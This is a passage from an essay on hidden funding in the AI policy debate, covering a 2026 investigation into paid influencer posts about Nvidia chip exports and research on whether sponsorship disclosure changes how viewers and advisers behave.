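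All of this would be easy to fix. A producer could keep one page listing every funder, with amounts and conditions, link to it from each video's description, and name the main funder aloud in films on disputed subjects. The main drawback would be some awkwardness, because critics can easily use a funder's name to dismiss a film without watching it.

### Undisclosed posts for the AI industry

The best-documented case of hidden payments in the AI debate involves posts that mostly favoured the industry. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that somebody had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles about AI. The campaigns ran for over a year, and the last one ended on 10 November. Most of the posts didn't mention payment.

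The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some of the articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three took a cautious line on AI. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the group that had offered TikTok creators money for scripted videos.

The evidence comes from the links. When someone clicked on one, their browser usually passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. The address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. Dowdell connected it to Urban Legend, a marketing company that recruits influencers, in several ways:

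- In 2021, links on a domain that WIRED later tied to Urban Legend already passed through the same address.
- Many of the links ended at pages whose addresses named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.
- An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from 2023 included terms under which creators earn fees for clicks, sign-ups or donations.
- An influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links publicly invited followers to become paid influencers too, with a referral link to Urban Legend.

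This is strong evidence that the influencers used links from a company that pays for results. It doesn't prove that all of them were paid for every post, which is presumably why Dowdell wrote "likely". Urban Legend declined to comment.

The evidence about who was behind the campaigns is much weaker. Nvidia would benefit from articles in favour of selling its chips, but so might many people who had nothing to do with the campaigns. Dowdell also links some of the campaigns to Innovation Council Action, a group connected to David Sacks, partly because those campaigns promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser. This suggests a connection, but a client outside the group could have chosen the same articles.

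Later coverage omitted these qualifications. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, states the payments as fact, and the article's summary describes all 80 influencers as promoting chip exports. In Model Republic's account, 80 was the total across all the AI campaigns.

Model Republic also has a side in this debate. It is published by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes its work as monitoring technology companies and countering "corporate propaganda". On its fundraising page, *The Midas Project* says it refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, has also sought funding on Manifund, the platform that supports many AI safety videos. Readers can still check the main finding themselves, because Model Republic published its data and anyone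 can follow a link to see where it goes.

An earlier investigation reported a similar pattern. In January 2026, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of an advanced Nvidia chip to China, influencers began attacking a Republican bill to review such exports. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argued that the influencers all seemed to be working from one script. Similar wording is weaker evidence of payment than tracked links, because people who agree also copy each other.

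Hidden funding has turned up on both sides, in a large campaign by the industry's allies and an attempted one to warn about AI. In the second case, whoever offered Sabine Hossenfelder money for a frightening script wouldn't tell her who the client was. Nobody knows how many other campaigns remain hidden. Dowdell could find Urban Legend's campaigns because it pays by the click and therefore has to track clicks, but a foundation or campaign group that secretly paid a flat fee would leave no such trail. The known cases therefore don't establish that people who warn about AI disclose their funding while the industry's allies don't.

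### Do viewers notice, and does it help?

Researchers have tested disclosure mostly on advertising, and nobody seems to have run a good experiment on AI explainers. Across the advertising studies, small labels often fail. In a 2016 experiment by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, fewer than one in ten people recognised that a labelled article on a news page was an advertisement.

The length and timing of a disclosure affect how well it works. In 2012 Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens showed people a television programme containing sponsored content, with no disclosure label, a three-second label or a six-second label. The six-second label made viewers more critical of the sponsored content and, as a result, somewhat less favourable to the brand. Both labels also made viewers more likely to remember the brand, which might offset the harm to the sponsor. Two years later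 the same researchers found that a label worked better before or during the sponsored content than after it. This is a reason not to wait until the end of a film to thank its funder.

In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues, including Boerman and van Reijmersdal, combined the results of many such studies. On average, disclosure helped people recognise and resist sponsored content. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and made the source seem less credible.

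Whether that is good depends on the content. A label works if it makes people doubt a misleading advertisement, but it leaves them less well informed if it makes them reject a correct explanation of how neural networks learn. Most of these experiments measured whether people became more suspicious, not whether they judged the content more accurately. To test disclosure on explainers, a researcher would need to show people sound and unsound arguments, with and without a disclosure, and measure whether the disclosure helped them tell the two apart.

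Naming a group that nobody has heard of may not help viewers much. In a 2015 study by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, a political attack advertisement from an unknown group worked better than the same advertisement from a candidate, but the advantage disappeared when people learned who the group's donors were. The finding supports Dossier's complaint about Tarbell, and it applies equally to Build American AI and ControlAI.

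More worryingly, disclosure may change the person who makes it. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they received advice from someone who had examined it closely. All guessers earned more for being accurate, as did some advisers. Other advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and some of the guessers they advised knew about this conflict of interest.

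| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their figures by about $4 when the guessers knew of the conflict. Guessers discounted the advice by nearly $3 more, but that wasn't enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so advisers earned more and guessers earned less. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning had freed them from the duty to be fair, or exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount what they said.

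A filmmaker might reason the same way: "We told everyone that a campaign paid for this, so they know what to expect." But the experiment resembles some payment terms much more than others. Urban Legend's are very close, because its influencers earn more when their audience does what the client wants. A creator with a year's grant isn't paid more for each viewer who becomes frightened, although the hope of another grant may have a similar but weaker effect. Filmmakers also have a public reputation to protect, unlike the anonymous advisers in the experiment.

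Disclosure can improve behaviour if people know about the requirement early enough to change what they agree to. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they would have to disclose it. A creator who knows the narrator must say "the sponsor approved this script" has a reason to refuse sponsor approval before signing the contract.
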